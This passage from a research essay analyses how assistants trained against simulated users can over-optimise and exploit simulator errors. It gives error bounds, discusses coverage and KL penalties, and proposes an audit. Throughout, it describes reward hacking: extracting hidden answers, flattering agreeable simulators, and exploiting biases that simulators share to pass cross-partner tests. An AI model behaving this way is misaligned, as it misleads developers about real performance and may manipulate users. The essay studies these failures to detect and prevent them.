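where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted well as $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, although for the smallest scorer plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. That 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

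If simulators behave the same way, recording more human conversations will let developers train only a little longer before the real score falls. This is an extrapolation, because Aouad and colleagues scored single answers and selected among answers that a fixed model had written.

The training of simulators also provides direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues expected a simulator to exploit a fixed discriminator. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that a discriminator trained only once could make the simulated conversations easier to tell from real ones. Retraining the discriminator during the simulator's training prevented this.

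### Errors in the reward and errors in the replies

A reward model scores a finished answer, and a simulated user can do the same. In the training method of Naous and colleagues, the assistant's reward is the simulated user's own hidden rating, so the user is a reward model in the ordinary sense, and a high rating from it is enough for a high reward.

A simulated user's replies can also steer the conversation while something else sets the reward. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, a database check set the reward, so the agent could gain reward by using the simulated customer's hints but not by winning its praise.

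Dann and colleagues put both kinds of error into one inequality. Let $r$ and $P$ be the true rewards and the true odds of what happens next, and $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ the simulator's versions. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's simulated and real values differ by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\Big[\,|r-\hat r|+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the situations that the policy reaches. The total variation distance, TV, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reply error of 0.01 counts nine times as much as a reward error of 0.01, because a wrong reply can affect everything that follows.

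This is a worst case. An objective check makes it less likely, because an error in a reply then matters only if it changes the final result.

The parallel holds for whole policies but not for individual messages. The simulator and the scorer together assign each policy a number, just as a reward model assigns one to each answer, and training can exploit an error in either. But the simulator's reply to a message isn't a score. To benefit from a reply, the assistant has to provoke it and then use it, sometimes several turns later.

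### How small errors add up

Suppose that at every possible point in a conversation, the simulated user's next message differs from a person's by a total variation distance of at most $e$. The assistant is the same in both cases, and the same check gives the finished conversation a score between 0 and 1. After $T$ turns,

$$|J(\pi,u)-J(\pi,h)|\;\le\;1-(1-e)^T .$$

To see why, we can match up the random choices in the two conversations so that the simulated user and the person send the same message with probability at least $1-e$ at each turn, provided the conversations have been identical so far. All $T$ messages then match with probability at least $(1-e)^T$. Matching conversations get the same score, and the scores of any other pair differ by at most 1.

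*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same factor from the overlap between the two distributions, with the error measured as $\epsilon_T=2e$. Older proofs added up the errors at each step, so the total probability counted as wrong can exceed 100%.

| Error per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
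| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

With $e=0.05$ and ten turns, the scores can differ by up to 0.40, and a simple exploit reaches this limit exactly. Suppose the simulated user reveals the answer 5% of the time when the assistant asks for it, while a person never does. An assistant that can't solve the task but asks ten times succeeds in 40% of simulated conversations and in none with people.

The limit by Wang, Yuan and colleagues grows with the square of the number of turns. The limit here grows more slowly because only the finished conversation receives a score.

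The gap between existing simulators and people is far larger than 0.05. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 29% of people's messages had at most three words, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. If a gap of 28 percentage points held at every turn, the limit after ten turns would be 0.96, which is too high to be reassuring. Yet no simulator in that comparison raised the agent's success rate by more than about 14 points. Most differences in wording evidently don't affect whether the agent completes the task, at least for an agent that hasn't trained to exploit them.

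### Why average accuracy is no guarantee

The limit holds only if the simulator's error is small at every possible point in a conversation, including points that no person has ever reached. Developers usually measure the simulator's average error on recorded conversations, which cover only the situations that earlier assistants led people into.

Suppose a simulator is perfect in 99% of recorded situations and completely wrong in the other 1%. Its average error is 0.01. If that average held everywhere, the difference after ten turns would be at most 0.10. But if the 1% contains a way to get undeserved reward, training will push the assistant towards it. An assistant that spends half its turns in those situations faces an average error of 0.5.

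Dann and colleagues express this with a coverage constant $\kappa$. It is the smallest number for which

$$d_\pi(s,a)\le\kappa\,d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$$

holds for every policy of interest, where $d_\pi$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and $d_{\text{data}}$ is how often that occurs in the data. Their guarantee multiplies the average error by $\kappa$. In the example $\kappa$ is at least 50, which turns 0.01 into 0.5. If a policy can reach a situation that the recordings never contain, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the guarantee disappears.

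A simulator can therefore pass a test on held-out human conversations and still be a poor training partner. A developer would have to test it again on conversations with the trained assistant.

### Where "any" fails

In a two-player zero-sum game, a partner that plays a Nash equilibrium has no weakness to exploit. A network that had learned to play Kuhn poker perfectly would be such a partner, so not every fixed partner can be exploited.

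The parallel is also weaker than it seems for the famous attacks on game-playing programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues wanted only to beat KataGo, and their score measured exactly that, so $\epsilon(\pi)$ was zero. The wins count as over-optimisation only if one treats the win rate as a measure of skill at Go. A simulated user is much closer to a reward model because it stands in for real people.

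Gains with a simulated partner can also carry over to people. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a frozen simulator that had learned from human conversations, and people preferred that assistant to the untrained one 58% of the time. In terms of the selection formula, an assistant with much to learn can improve in ways that outweigh the simulator's errors. A shared goal also helps, as it did in the kitchen game.

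Penalizing a policy's KL divergence from the pretrained model limits which strategies training can find. If the pretrained model makes a certain move in a share $p$ of conversations, a policy that always makes it has a divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$ nats. For a trick that the pretrained model tries once in a million conversations, that minimum is 13.8 nats, so a strict penalty can prevent the policy from learning it.

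The KL penalty does little against an exploit that is already common. Bao and colleagues' untrained agent went ahead without hearing the customer's approval in 18% of test cases, and a policy that did so every time could diverge from it by as little as 1.7 nats. The penalty also doesn't distinguish exploits from improvements. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like stopping training early, because the real score depended only on how far the policy had drifted. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

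Adversaries are trained with the intent to exploit and assistants aren't, but exploitation can arise without being intended or specifically rewarded. Gao and colleagues' small scorers failed although nobody set out to attack them. Gleave and colleagues rewarded their robot adversaries only for winning, with no extra reward for confusing the victim rather than playing well.

The more important difference is whether the learner can raise its score without exploiting its partner's weaknesses. KataGo's adversary had no other realistic way to win, because ordinary good play doesn't beat KataGo. An assistant can earn reward by becoming more helpful, but as those improvements run out, exploits become a relatively better way to earn it. This could explain why the decline in Zeng and colleagues' experiment came only after hundreds of training steps, although narrow practice could also explain it.

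### Why simulated users may be easier to exploit

KataGo learned from millions of games in which any mistake could make it lose. Most simulated users have had no comparable training in resisting a misleading partner. Many are language models trained to be helpful, which is nearly the opposite. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-Opus-4 were among the simulators whose behaviour least resembled people's, and links this to their agreeable manner. It did not measure exploitability, but an agreeable user is an obvious target for an assistant whose reward depends on approval.

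Unlike a Go program, a simulated user often has information that the assistant needs and that it could reveal, such as the goal or even the correct answer. The rules of Go also limit an attacker to a choice of a few hundred moves each turn, while an assistant can write anything. And a conversation has no undisputed winner, so the scorer may add weaknesses of its own.

Exploits may also be harder to notice. *MIMESIS* warns that simulators from different model families may share biases. If so, an assistant could exploit a habit common to most language models and still pass a cross-partner test that uses those models as partners.

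It is less clear whether more capable assistants will exploit simulators more. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with six billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, but they compared only those two sizes in detail. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. Assistants have become far more capable since then.

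### An audit for simulated users

The parallel suggests a two-step test to run before using a simulator for training. First, the developer freezes the simulator and the scorer and trains a policy to maximise the simulated score, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Second, the developer examines how the policy wins and whether its gains carry over to other partners. Deriu and colleagues took the first step for scorers of single replies, and researchers who attacked robots and Go programs took both steps for games. Nobody seems to have published both steps for a simulated user.

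The audit should use several starting points and methods, because a single training run can miss an exploit. Timbers and colleagues' first attack on AlphaZero mostly failed, and they found how exploitable the program was only after changing the training schedule. The audit should also record how much training and drift each exploit required, since an exploit that appears after 2 nats of drift is more urgent than one that appears after 20.

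The developer also needs to test whether the audit can find flaws, for example by planting a known one in a copy of the simulator and seeing whether the policy discovers it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) introduces suitable flaws into simulators to test evaluation methods. The altered simulators approve work with errors or missing requirements, lose the whole list of constraints in the user's profile, or favour one agent by playing down its mistakes.

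Another of their flaws is that the simulated user stays dissatisfied even when the work is good. A score-maximising policy would tend to avoid such a user's complaints, so the audit mainly finds errors that make an assistant look too good. Finding errors that make an assistant look too bad requires good conversations that the simulator underrates.

If the score rises, the developer can start looking for the cause by having new judges rescore the same conversations. If the gain disappears, the policy was probably exploiting the original judge. If it remains, the developer can change the simulator and keep the same scorer. For example, if the policy seems to be extracting answers, using a version of the simulator that doesn't know the answer should remove the advantage. This resembles the masking test on the robots.

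*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tried a quicker check on a language model that had learned to write plans for simulated systems of rules. The researchers showed the model 441 pairs of its plans, in which one plan had earned points and the other hadn't, and asked which the scoring system would rate higher. The model couldn't reliably pick the right one. The researchers take this as evidence that it hadn't simply learned the simulator's preferences. The evidence is useful but fairly weak, since a policy may have learned a habit that earns points without being able to recognise it when asked. People also checked the actions the simulator had recorded from plans, and found its reading reasonable in 79 of 92 judgments.

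Only a test with real people can show whether a policy's gains with simulated users carry over to them. A full trial is expensive, and a policy trained purely to maximise a score may be unpleasant or harmful to talk to. A cheaper first step is to stop the simulated conversations just before the simulated user's decisive reply and ask people what they would write next. Comparing their answers with the simulator's replies gives an estimate of its error at the points where the policy benefits from that error.

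The same answers could help repair the simulator. Dann and colleagues alternate between finding situations where a simulator is wrong and retraining it on real data from those situations. They tested this on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Policies trained entirely in the repaired simulators came close to the best possible performance in all four, while policies trained in ordinary learned simulators failed in three. But their search takes a million steps in the real environment, and for a simulated user those steps would have to be interactions with real people.

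A gain that carries over to real users isn't necessarily good for them. *MIMESIS* notes that a higher reward doesn't show that the learned behaviour benefits people, especially in persuasion tasks, where the agent's objective may conflict with their interests. Flattery or pressure might work on both the simulator and people, and so pass the transfer test. Someone still has to read the conversations and judge whether the assistant's methods are acceptable.
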